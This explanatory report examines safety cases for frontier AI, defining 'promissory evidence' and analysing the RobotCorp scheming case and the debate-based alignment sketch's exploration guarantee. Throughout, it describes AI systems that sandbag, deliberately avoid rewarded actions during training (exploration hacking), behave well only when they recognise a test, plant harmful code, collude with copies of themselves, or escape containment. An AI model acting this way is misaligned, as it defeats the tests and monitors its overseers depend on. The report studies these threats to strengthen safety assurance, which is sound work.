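# Promissory evidence from interpretability in AI safety cases: what it can and cannot establish

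## Safety cases and the evidence they rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that aims to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and self-driving cars. In recent years, researchers, governments and some AI companies have worked on adapting the format to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Some published safety cases for advanced AI rely at one or more points on a method that nobody has yet made to work. Often that method is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model while it runs. How much a promised method strengthens a safety case depends on where the argument uses it and what else supports the argument.

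Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace safety cases to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where developers used to show that a design was safe by showing that it followed set rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their own systems thoroughly. In a safety case, the developer must instead argue that the system poses no unacceptable risk, to a reader who assumes that it does until convinced otherwise. Typically the developer writes the case before a major decision, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Critics complain that they give false assurance, because an adequate case is so hard to write and to check.

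In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set out its programme in *Safety cases at AISI*, which takes its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard. The case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given application in a given environment, so an argument about a model running in a sealed data centre does not cover the same model on a public website. A case must also state its objective, which can be a number. One illustration in *Safety cases for frontier AI* defines unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Nobody can observe a system for long enough to measure a rate that low, so the case has to reason from things that people can observe.

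### Claims, arguments and evidence

The detailed AI safety cases from the UK institute and its collaborators use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which lays out the reasoning as a tree. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. The writer starts with a broad claim, such as "the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk", and breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to address directly with evidence. Each branch ends in an evidence node, which may contain test results, a mathematical proof, a survey of experts or a record of how the developer works.

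An argument, in this notation, is the link between a claim and whatever stands beneath it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use three kinds:

- Decomposition splits a claim into several subclaims.
- Substitution replaces a claim with one other claim that is easier to support.
- Evidence incorporation ties a claim to a piece of evidence and explains why the evidence is enough.

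Decomposition and substitution each need a side-claim, a stated reason why the subclaims are enough to establish the claim above them. The only exception is a decomposition whose subclaims logically imply the claim. A defeater is something that, if true, would mean the evidence no longer supports the claim. A good case lists its defeaters and explains what the developer has done about each.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), for example, addresses whether a model could help an amateur attack computer systems. One part of the tree concerns the model's skill at finding security flaws in software.

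| Element | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The model is poor at finding vulnerabilities in real software |
| Subclaim (by substitution) | The model scores no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of vulnerability-finding exercises |
| Side-claim | The exercises and the test conditions are representative of real attacks |
| Evidence | The scores, with an independent review of how the evaluators ran the test |
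| Defeater | The evaluators, under commercial pressure, chose exercises that the model does badly on |

Even if the scores are beyond dispute, the claim at the top fails if the exercises have little to do with real attacks, so much of the difficulty lies in the side-claim. To support it, Goemans and colleagues suggest asking experts and running the same exercises on people of known skill, and they concede that volunteers in a study may not resemble real attackers in motive or circumstance. They leave side-claims elsewhere in the template without evidence, so a case can rest on real data and still include an unsupported step. One of these side-claims, which the template marks as an assumption, is that a model's score could understate its ability only if evaluators did not try hard enough to draw the ability out or the model underperformed on purpose.

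### Why the evidence runs short

The makers of an aircraft control system can check the finished system against its specification. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that a large AI model has no such specification. Its developers train it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. Their evidence comes mostly from testing the model.

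For a while that was enough, because the developer only had to show that the model was incapable of the harm in question. Researchers call this an inability argument, and the vulnerability example above is one. Goemans and colleagues chose it for their template because they considered it the simplest and best understood kind. Developers can also argue that safeguards would stop the model even if it attempted the harm (a control argument), or that the model will not do the harm even if it could (a trustworthiness argument). *Safety cases for frontier AI* adds deference, in which the developer relies on other AI systems' judgment that the model is safe.

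An inability argument no longer works once the model gains the capability in question, and Buhl and colleagues expected in 2024 that continued progress would bring models to that point. They also noted that developers will come to depend on newer, untried kinds of argument when models are more dangerous and mistakes are more serious. UK AISI's own work has moved the same way. Its *Safety Cases* lists a cyber inability template from December 2024, a control sketch from January 2025 and a debate sketch from May 2025. The debate sketch is presented as the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument, which it calls an alignment safety case. This kind of argument aims to show that a system will not, of its own accord, act in ways that could lead to egregious harm, even though it is able to.

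Test results are weaker evidence that a model will not cause harm than that it cannot. If a model fails at a dangerous task after evaluators have tried hard enough to make it succeed, the failure puts an upper limit on its ability. Good behavior in a test is only a sample, and the safety case depends on the model behaving well in situations nobody tested, including ones where it has some reason to act differently. A model that can tell tests from real use could behave well only in tests.

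*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models can recognise evaluations, using 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial developer's family the newest model scored highest. The benchmark tests whether a model can identify a test when asked outright. It does not test whether a model in the middle of a task raises the question by itself or acts on the answer, which the paper considers too hard to measure well yet. The paper does cite signs that models raise the question unprompted. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which its Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose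 from 20% to 80% over the course of training. Such remarks give only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, since it may do so without mentioning it.

In CAE terms, this is a defeater for every evidence node that rests on a behavioural test. In an inability argument, the defeater is sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms. Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging hypothetical in 2024 and offered a partial answer, which was to train the model further on worked examples of the task. If the examples suit the model, this should bring out an ability it was holding back. It is hard to see an equivalent for good conduct, because further training on examples of good behaviour would produce a model that passes the test whether or not it would behave well elsewhere.

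The remaining kind of evidence does not depend on how the model behaves when it is watched. Buhl, Sett and colleagues suggested looking for it in the model's internals and its training process, but added that even developers did not yet understand their models at that level. UK AISI's alignment research agenda of May 2025 focuses on the training process. It proposes relying on asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method yields a system with some stated property if it gets enough resources, such as training time and good human judgements. The developer must still show that training reached the end point that the proof assumes, and the agenda expects this to require some understanding of the model's internals too. The debate sketch takes this approach, while a sketch that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024 uses evidence from the internals directly.

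### The vocabulary of internals and training

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer using its weights, which are numbers set during training. Interpretability covers methods that explain or predict a model's behaviour from its activations or weights. Much of this work looks for features, which are directions or units in the activations that researchers interpret as representing a concept, such as a place name or a false statement. A single unit rarely corresponds to a single concept, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. People or other models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it, and these labels can be wrong.

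Two other tools are less demanding. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations, using examples where they already know the answer. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, for instance by adding or removing a direction, to see how its behaviour changes. In the work that Li and colleagues survey, one group trained probes that could read from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, whether its input was a test, which shows that the activations contain this information. Other groups steered models along directions related to test awareness and saw safety-relevant behaviour shift, which is evidence that the models use the information.

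In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, a scoring rule rewards them, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely. This depends on exploration, which means trying varied actions, because the algorithm cannot strengthen an action that the model never takes. In the simplest textbook case, the model picks from a fixed list of actions, taking action *a* with probability π(*a*). The expected push on that action's score is π(*a*) × (*r*(*a*) − *r̄*), where *r*(*a*) is the action's reward and *r̄* is the model's average reward. Suppose the model nearly always plays a strategy worth 0.6 and plays one worth 0.9 once in a thousand tries. The push towards the better strategy is then about 0.001 × 0.3, or 0.0003. If the probability of playing it is zero, there is no push, and training levels off at 0.6 with the same reward curve as if 0.6 were the best available.

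A model may fail to try a good strategy during training by chance. It may also deliberately avoid highly rewarded actions so that training will not reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. A proof about fully trained models does not apply to a model that has done this. The debate sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the trained model is not missing substantial reward from strategies it did not try.

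To test whether a method would catch a hidden flaw, researchers deliberately build models that they know have one. They call these "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. In one design from the UK institute's agenda, a red team (people who try to make a safety method fail) gives a model bad goals, using whatever training data and methods it chooses. A second team, which does not know what the first one did, then applies the alignment method being tested. The method is scored by how much of the bad behaviour remains. The agenda lists model organisms of exploration hacking among the things the institute would like someone to build.

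### What a sketch is for

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues state in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. The UK institute and its partners instead publish templates and sketches. A template is a rough argument that a developer can fill in for a particular system. A sketch is a best guess at the argument for one system, with hypothetical details where the facts do not exist yet.

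UK AISI explained in 2024 that a safety case for much more advanced models would have to make assumptions about future experimental results or methods not yet developed. It preferred to make these assumptions detailed, because readers can find gaps more easily in a detailed sketch than in a general one, even though a detailed sketch applies to fewer systems. Its examples included interpretability, which a case might use to detect misalignment, with a red team or other evidence to show that the detector is accurate, or to remove misalignment from the model. By May 2025, the institute's agenda focused on finding and filling the gaps in such sketches. Its alignment team would break proposals down into sketches, leave the unfilled parts open, and fund specialists in fields such as complexity theory and game theory to work on them.

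This works well for planning research. A reader who wants to know whether a system is safe needs to be more careful, because CAE diagrams use the same kind of box for existing evidence, such as a finished set of test scores, and promissory evidence, such as a method that someone hopes to invent.

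## What counts as promissory evidence

Promissory evidence is an evidence node in a safety case that contains a method or result nobody has yet demonstrated for the claim it supports. This report introduces the term because safety engineers have no settled name for such evidence. In *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), written with the neuroscientist John Eccles, Karl Popper had already used "promissory materialism" for the view that brain science will eventually explain the mind in physical terms. He objected that its defenders offered a prophecy about future research in place of an argument. A safety case is open to the same objection if readers cannot tell which parts depend on research that nobody has done.

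The words "for the claim it supports" matter because the same result can be ordinary evidence for one claim and promissory evidence for another. For example, the probes for test awareness in Llama-3.3-70B are ordinary evidence about Llama. If another company cited them in a safety case for its own newest model, they would be promissory, because nobody has trained or checked such a probe on that model.

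Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a widely used alternative to CAE, and its standard includes a check that fits this definition. Under the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), reviewers should confirm that each item of evidence exists and supports the claim above it. Promissory evidence fails this check because either there is nothing to inspect or the available results are about a different system.

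### Grades of promise

The work needed to fulfil a promise ranges from an afternoon's effort to a scientific breakthrough. A practice case by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, covers most of this range. The team spent twelve weeks trying out a method for checking whether the people who approve an AI system understand it well enough to do so. Their main trial concerned RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp wants its programmers to use a coding agent, based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5, that writes and submits changes to software. The team asked what would happen if the agent were scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal that the company did not intend. A flaw that it planted in the code could cause a robot to injure someone.

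In the table, the Llama example comes from the earlier discussion of probes and the others from the RobotCorp case.

| Grade | What exists today | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blank node | A claim with no evidence named beneath it | The robots have physical limits that no software can override |
| Named method that does not exist | A description of what the method would do | An analysis of everything the agent has ever submitted, to find attacks split across several changes; the team found no standard precedent for it |
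| Method shown only elsewhere | Results from small models or other models | A probe for test awareness that works on Llama-3.3-70B |
| Working method not yet run on this system | A usable procedure and a plan to apply it | A drill in which staff set off a real alarm and time how long the agent takes to shut down |
| Weak result (not promissory) | A result for this system and this claim | Google DeepMind's tests of how stealthily its model can act |

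Promissory evidence differs from a weak result because no one has run the test yet. Barrett and colleagues assessed Google DeepMind's tests and found that they only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the stealth needed for serious sabotage. The human scores used for comparison were noisy, and on two of the five tasks the comparison came out the opposite way. A reviewer can examine those results now and decide how far to discount them, but the shutdown drill has not been run, so it has no results to examine.

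The grades rank evidence by how much work remains, which is a poor guide to how strong the evidence will be. The drill is nearly ready to run, but it would reveal little about whether RobotCorp could spot a well-hidden attack. The analysis of the agent's full history would address that question directly, though it is much further off. A method shown only on other models is probably the easiest grade to mistake for ordinary evidence, because it comes with numbers from a real experiment.

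### Undeveloped goals, assumptions, defeaters and forecasts

GSN already has a way to mark unfinished work. In GSN, claims are "goals" and items of evidence are "solutions". A hollow diamond beneath a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning that the author has deliberately left the claim without further argument. An undeveloped goal corresponds to a blank node. The diamond can also go on a strategy, which describes how one set of claims supports another, but not on a solution.

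A solution in GSN is a circle containing a noun phrase, such as "Fault tree for hazard H1", that refers to a piece of evidence. As in CAE, the symbol is the same whether or not the evidence exists yet. An author who draws a solution beneath a goal also asserts that the evidence is enough to establish the goal. GSN does have a placeholder mark that can go on a solution to show that someone must later replace its contents with something concrete. However, the mark is meant for reusable patterns, where an author might leave a slot for the name of a hazard, and authors normally have to fill every slot before they deliver the case.

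If evidence is missing, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises the author to search for more. If the search fails, the author should weaken the lowest claim until the existing evidence covers it, then work up the tree, revising every claim that depended on it. An author who uses promissory evidence instead leaves the claim at full strength and reserves a place beneath it for the missing evidence. That can be a reasonable choice in a draft, provided the author is clear about the state of the evidence.

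In GSN, an assumption is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", which the author treats as true without undertaking to support it. With promissory evidence, the author does undertake to find support, though the attempt might fail. The RobotCorp team replaced one of Google DeepMind's assumptions with promissory evidence. The assumption was that the oversight that stops human employees from doing severe harm would work just as well on an AI. The team wrote that "An argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case", and dropped the assumption because it involved no quantity and no measurement could support or undermine it.

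The replacement is a claim that code review will stop at least a certain share, *E*, of the harmful changes that testers plant. The testers play an attacker who writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, has read the whole review process and can spread an attack over any number of changes. RobotCorp gained no evidence by switching, because nobody has measured *E*, but it now has a claim that a test could refute.

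Missing evidence is not a defeater, because there is no link yet between evidence and claim to break, and the gap alone gives no reason to think the claim false. Authors can still list defeaters in advance, which helps them plan the work. For example, RobotCorp intends to check code with several tools chosen for their different methods. If the tools all miss the same defects, using several is no better than using one. The team recorded this as a defeater and added a measurement of whether the tools miss the same defects to its list of evidence to gather.

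Forecasts are about whether and when a method will work. In their debate sketch, for example, Buhl and colleagues are optimistic about finding exploration guarantees, although they do not yet know how to get one, and they hope that better techniques will make the whole argument much stronger. Such forecasts are relevant to anyone deciding whether to fund the research, but they do little to support the claim that a particular model is honest. Even if everyone knew that a reliable lie detector for AI models would exist next year, they would still not know what it would find. A promise of evidence therefore involves two uncertainties, whether the method will work and whether its result will support the claim, and a forecast of technical progress addresses only the first.

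### Early cases and what they permit

Unfinished safety cases are normal in established industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the safety case as a document that engineers start when development begins and maintain until they retire the system. Much of the evidence cannot exist at the start because there is nothing to test yet. Early versions can safely contain promises of later evidence because each version gives permission only for the next step.

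The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its predecessor licensed most American reactors in two steps. To get a construction permit, a company submitted a preliminary safety report. If a safety feature still needed research, the report had to identify it, describe the research and give a schedule for settling the question before the planned end of construction. To run the reactor, the company also needed an operating licence, and the final report for that licence had to include the results of the promised research. Engineers on British defence projects have followed a similar sequence, writing a preliminary safety case once they have the requirements, an interim case after the first design work and an operational case just before the equipment enters service.

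The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group notes that the people who will eventually have to accept the system often cannot confirm that an early case's interim conclusion is acceptable. The author should instead seek a "non-negative" response from them, meaning that they see no serious flaw in the reasoning or weakness in the evidence so far.

AI developers have mostly not worked in stages like this. Feakins and colleagues criticize safety cases for frontier AI for concentrating on the decision to deploy and relying on testers having found nothing wrong with the finished model. In aerospace, they argue, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing is one step among many. This criticism also matters for promissory evidence, because if a developer writes its first safety case when it wants to release a model, there is no earlier stage at which a promise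 would have been acceptable. And if the developer starts a new document for each release, nobody has to report what became of the promises in the last one.

### RobotCorp's project gate

The RobotCorp team tried to write a case for deployment but could not. They had hoped to build on Google DeepMind's argument that its model lacked the ability to scheme, but that argument concerned use inside Google, under Google's own oversight. It also addressed only severe harm, which its reviewers took to mean losses of more than $1 billion. RobotCorp's limits were $10 million in losses and no deaths.

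Barrett and colleagues widened the system under discussion to include code review, physical safety measures on the robots and a procedure for withdrawing the agent's work. They also changed the decision the case supports. RobotCorp's head of product development would now use the case to decide whether to pay for building the controls and gathering the evidence. This would happen at a project gate, a scheduled review at which a company decides whether to continue a project. Deployment would wait for a later gate.

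The claim at the top of the tree is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm through its use over three months. The team divided this allowance between the possible causes:

- human malice: 1 in 20,000
- mistakes by the agent: 1 in 40,000
- scheming by the agent: 1 in 40,000

The team developed only the scheming branch in detail, and its most detailed part deals with code review. All eight evidence nodes there are marked "To be gathered". Without results, the team could not assess how strongly the evidence supported the claims or how much doubt would remain.

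The case makes a conditional argument that if RobotCorp builds the controls and they pass the planned tests, it could then make a case for deployment. Barrett and colleagues state that they are not arguing that the agent is safe to deploy now. This kind of argument is useful for a funding decision because it can show that a project is hopeless, if the top claim would not follow even when every test succeeded, and because it identifies which tests the company would need to pay for.

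The case is still incomplete as an argument for funding. The team acknowledge that nobody compared the cost of the controls and tests with the expected gain in productivity. They also have no target value for *E*, so they could score the code review in a test but couldn't tell whether it had passed. A scheming agent could do harm through the robots' software or by attacking RobotCorp's own systems, such as its finances, but the claim about the robots' software uses up the entire 1 in 40,000 allowance for scheming. The team note that they have yet to settle how to split the allowance between the two routes.

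### A case for research and a case for deployment

A research case is an argument that further work deserves funding, while a deployment case is an argument that the system is safe enough to use. Promissory evidence belongs in a research case because the document's purpose is to help the company decide whether to pursue that work. If the company decides wrongly, it loses time and money or abandons a project it could restart later. A research case still needs some evidence of its own, such as a pilot study, a cost estimate or a reason to expect the method can be made to work.

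The effect of promissory evidence in a deployment case depends on its place in the argument. If a promissory node is load-bearing, meaning that the top claim doesn't follow without it, the developer has not yet shown that the system is safe. A promissory node elsewhere in the tree may do no harm. For example, a developer might have strong evidence that a model is incapable of some attack, and add that it hopes to confirm this by inspecting the model's internals. If the inspection method is never developed, the existing evidence still supports the claim.

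A research case can easily be mistaken for a deployment case. The top claim in RobotCorp's tree is about the probability of harm in use, even though the decision is about funding, and the document explains that decision in a separate part. Someone who saw only the diagram could reasonably take it for a deployment case. A top claim such as "the planned tests, if passed, would justify deployment" would avoid the confusion. Published sketches can be misread in a similar way when people quote them without their caveats. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can currently make a strong alignment argument from their sketch, so it is best read as a research case.

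The comparison with nuclear licensing is limited because testing a capable AI model may itself be dangerous. A reactor without fuel cannot melt down, so a permit to build one exposes the public to little radiation risk, but AI developers have to run a model to find out how it behaves. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI systems may break out of the closed environments meant to contain them, and they cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Gathering promised evidence can therefore require a smaller deployment case to show that the tests are safe to run, and that case has to rest on existing evidence.

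### Borderline cases

Suppose a developer's safety case for this year's model cites how well a detector for deceptive answers worked on last year's. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group treats evidence from an earlier version of a system as a possible relevance problem. Under the definition given here, the evidence is promissory for the new model unless the developer can support a side-claim that the differences between the models do not affect the detector. If the detector had stayed accurate through several earlier updates, that would give the side-claim some support, and the evidence would be weak rather than promissory. If the developer only asserted that the models are similar, the evidence would still be promissory.

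RobotCorp's claim about code review applies only to one version of the model, with one set of surrounding software and one set of permissions. If any of these changes, RobotCorp's rule requires it to repeat the tests. Until the agent passes, it can propose changes to the code but cannot merge them into the product. The old results are still a good reason to expect that the repeat tests will be worth running.

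A monitor that will operate only after release is harder to classify. Its logs cannot exist beforehand, but the developer can often test the monitor in other ways. Before the agent works on a real product, RobotCorp can plant harmful changes, count how many its reviewers catch, and rehearse the shutdown. The claim that the monitor works then rests on existing evidence, and the logs serve as a later check. If the developer has run no such tests and relies on the future logs to show that the system is safe, the evidence is promissory.

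Some of RobotCorp's evidence can arise only during use. The claim covers any updates to the agent over the next three months, so the case needs test results for versions that do not exist yet. Under the rule about merging, an update that fails its tests, or that nobody has tested, cannot merge its code, so the company does not need to know in advance that every update will pass. Before release, it must show that the rule takes effect automatically and that the agent cannot get round it. Without a restriction of this kind, the company would be relying on test results that might never arrive, while the agent continued to work on its products.

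The last example is a proof that researchers have announced but not published. Buhl and colleagues based their debate sketch on a new form of debate that they listed as forthcoming. They believed it avoided the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater escapes defeat with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find with a practical amount of computation. The researchers who devised the method may already have had a complete proof, but readers of the sketch could not check it. The people who judge a safety case need to see the proof themselves, so an unpublished proof is promissory for any reviewer without access to it. A regulator who had read it in confidence could treat it as ordinary evidence.

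Once published, a proof is evidence only for the theorem it proves. The new method needs a stability condition, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities assigned during a debate must not greatly change the outcome. Where the condition fails, the method gives no answer, which is safe but would make the method of little use if it happened often. A developer would still have to find out how often the condition holds for the questions it wants to ask and obtain an exploration guarantee for its own model.

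## A worked case: the exploration guarantee in the debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues' debate sketch covers an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. The company keeps the agent in an offline datacentre and sends it tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 working days, such as improving how a piece of software stores its working context. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and can use the datacentre's machines without restriction. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. The main risk in the sketch is sabotage, where the agent fakes data or hides bugs in its code. A second copy of the model, which cannot run code, answers researchers' questions directly and would need its own similar safety case.

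The debate safety case assumes that the agent is somewhat better than humans at this work, so the company's staff cannot reliably judge the results by reading them. The company therefore trains the model by debate. One copy of the model defends an answer, another disputes it, and they narrow the disagreement until a human, or a model that imitates a human, can settle the small question that remains. The training algorithm rewards whichever copy the judge favours. Debates continue while the agent is in use, covering every answer and action, and the company frequently retrains the model on the results.

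### The four key claims

The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers. The case for safety has four parts, which the authors label by their place in the tree:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game (C2.1).
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases (C2.2).
3. During use, the error rate does not drift past a slightly higher limit, ε (C2.3).
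4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome (C1.2).

A debate is in equilibrium when neither debater could increase its reward by changing its policy, meaning how it plays across all debates. In an approximate equilibrium, a debater could still gain a little. The equilibrium is global if no policy change would increase a debater's reward, and local if that holds only for small changes.

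A proof about the game can establish claim 2 but not claim 1, which is about one trained model. For claim 4, the debate safety case assumes that every mistake is as harmful as it could be. It then argues that sabotage would require at least *Z* bad actions, and that the agent cannot take that many in one run.

### From claim 1 down to the exploration guarantee

Claim 1 has three subclaims: an efficient pair of debaters at a global equilibrium exists (C3.1), training has settled at a local equilibrium (C3.2), and this local equilibrium is also an approximate global one (C3.3).

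The developer can easily collect evidence for C3.2 by checking that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look reasonable. These observations cannot support C3.3, because rewards level off in the same way at either kind of equilibrium.

The debate safety case therefore breaks C3.3 down again into three claims: training could find a global equilibrium in a realistic time (C4.1), the main way to miss it is exploration hacking (C4.2), and exploration hacking has not happened (C4.3). C4.3 rests directly on evidence node E5.3, the exploration guarantee. The paper describes E5.3 as evidence that the system "has exhausted high-reward exploration options", so that training probably levelled off because it had reached the equilibrium. It calls the lack of any robust method for obtaining this evidence a major gap.

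The wording of E5.3 matters because it describes stronger evidence than C4.3 requires. If a developer could show that no high-reward options remained, that would rule out deliberate avoidance, bad luck and a training algorithm that got stuck, so C4.2 would be unnecessary. A developer who could show only that the model had not held back on purpose would still need C4.2, and the safety case leaves the evidence for C4.2 blank. Some of its ideas for obtaining the guarantee would provide only this weaker kind of evidence, such as using model organisms to argue that exploration hacking is unlikely.

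### What the debate protocol proves

A month after the sketch came out, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) provided the proof that the sketch depended on. Geoffrey Irving is an author of both.

The new debate protocol is a response to obfuscated arguments. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. She splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to see that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one of the ten claims is false. Neither can find which one, because that would require factoring the number. Under the older rules, her opponent has to pick the false claim, and he usually loses.

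Prover-estimator debate gives the opponent an easier job. The prover, Alice, makes the argument, and the estimator, Bob, only assigns probabilities. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states how likely he thinks "yes" is.
2. Alice breaks the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice earns a reward if these do not fit his earlier estimate and she has correctly said whether that estimate was too high or too low.
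4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it, with larger rewards at each level.
5. At the last level a human judges the remaining claim, and Alice earns a reward if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she said.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the prime-number example, Bob can say that one of the ten ranges contains a factor and give each a 10% chance. Alice cannot find the right range either, so she has no reliable way to gain from his uncertainty.

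This also works against some honest arguments, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. The protocol therefore needs a stability condition, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most *p* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × *p*. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100.

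The main result for training makes three assumptions:

- Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that her own argument raises.
- Her arguments are ρ-stable.
- Training has reached an approximate equilibrium in which Alice commits to a policy first and Bob responds to it.

The first two must hold for nearly all questions. Alice's answers are then correct with probability greater than 1 − 5δ, where δ is a small number that sets how strict the assumptions are. (The paper calls it ε, but it is a different quantity from the ε in the safety case.)

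Brown-Cohen and colleagues thus kept much of the promise by showing that an efficient pair of debaters exists and that the game rewards correct answers. However, their third assumption is claim 1 of the safety case, the claim that needs the exploration guarantee. They also treat the human judge's verdicts as the truth, so their theorem does not address whether human judges are reliable.

The result has two further limits. First, Bob needs more computing power than Alice by a factor that includes 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. That part is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Second, the proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and a developer has to hope that ordinary training finds him.

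The current version of the paper, dated July 2026, reports that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem. The original definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability, and three of the paper's six authors found and fixed it. Anyone who had used the earlier preprint as evidence for the node would have been relying on a faulty theorem. Reviewers may take some time to find a mistake, even after publication.

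### What fails without the guarantee

The proof makes it possible to work out how strong an exploration guarantee would have to be. Let α be the most that either debater could still gain by changing its policy, and let *d* be the number of levels of subclaims. The last steps of the proof give this limit:

error rate ≤ 3δ + 2 × α × ρ^(*d*+1)

An exploration guarantee is, in effect, evidence that α is small. With ρ = 4 from the drug example, three levels of subclaims and δ = 0.002, ρ^(*d*+1) is 4⁴, or 256, and the theorem guarantees an error rate below 1% as long as α is below 0.002/256, or about 0.0000078. For comparison, the final round of a debate is worth at most 1 point.

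Suppose also that the agent takes 500 actions in a run and that sabotage requires 20 bad ones. These figures are illustrative, since the sketch gives none.

| Reward still available from untried policies (α) | Limit on the error rate | Expected bad actions in 500, at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0000078 | 1% | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 5.7% | 29 |
| 0.001 | 52% | 259 |
| 0.002 | None (the formula gives more than 100%) | 500 |

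In the first row, if mistakes are independent, the agent would reach 20 bad actions in about three runs out of ten million. In the second row, the debaters have missed only one ten-thousandth of a point, but the limit allows more bad actions than sabotage requires. These are upper limits, so a model that misses some reward might still answer almost everything correctly, but the developer couldn't show that it does.

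The safety case depends on the exploration guarantee. Without E5.3, C4.3 has no support, so the claims above it, C3.3 and then C2.1, fail as well. Claim 2 is still true, because it describes only what happens at an equilibrium, but it no longer applies to this agent. Nothing then supports the figure ε′, and the calculation under claim 4 has no error rate to start from.

Other parts of the case depend on the exploration guarantee less visibly. Claim 3 relies on retraining during use, but retraining uses the same reward as the original training, so a model that avoided some winning arguments before can keep avoiding them. Claim 4 relies partly on a "checker", a version of the model that debates whether the finished paper contains false statements. The company accepts the paper only if it passes every one of several debates, and Buhl and colleagues say that the checker needs an exploration guarantee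 too. They hope to show that the model that imitates human judges is incapable of scheming. If they can't, they expect the case's other measures against scheming to cover it. The lack of a method for establishing the exploration guarantee would therefore weaken all four key claims, although the guarantee has only one box in the main diagram.

The theorem does narrow the problem somewhat. An honest Alice with stable arguments earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average whatever Bob does, which is about 0.004 points in the example. If Alice held back, her reward would fall below that known level and the developer would notice. A high reward is good evidence of honesty only if Bob was playing close to his best, because an Alice who lies can also do well against a Bob who lets her. The developer's main task is to show that Bob is not holding back. That may be hard, since the same model plays both parts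 and could cooperate with itself. A reply on behalf of UK AISI, in the comments on the forum version of the sketch, explains that exploration guarantees are meant to catch this kind of collusion, in which a debater gives up reward it could have earned by pointing out a flaw.

Even a sound guarantee would limit errors only on average. An error rate of 1% over 100 runs of 500 actions allows 500 bad actions, and an agent could take them all in one run. The safety case relies on frequent retraining to cut such a burst short. It suggests that a more exact version would limit total losses to the order of *Lk*√*T* + *L*ε′*T*, where *L* is the largest loss one decision can cause, *k* is the number of steps between retrainings and *T* is the total number of steps. The first term grows slowly with use, but the second grows in proportion to it, so the company would need to keep the error rate and the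 loss per mistake low for as long as it used the agent.

### The other evidence nodes

The exploration guarantee is the largest gap in the sketch, but several other nodes contained little or nothing in May 2025. In the table, M is an imaginary full debate that follows every possible argument and asks a judge about each one. M would take too much work for anyone to run, and the debate protocol is meant to get the same answers with much less.

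| Node | Claim it has to support | What the authors had | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E4.2 | Training has settled | A plan to check that improvement has slowed and outputs look reasonable | Observable, once there is a system to observe |
| E5.1 | Training can find the equilibrium in realistic time | A theorem about tabular games, in which a computer can list every option | Weak, because debate is not a tabular game |
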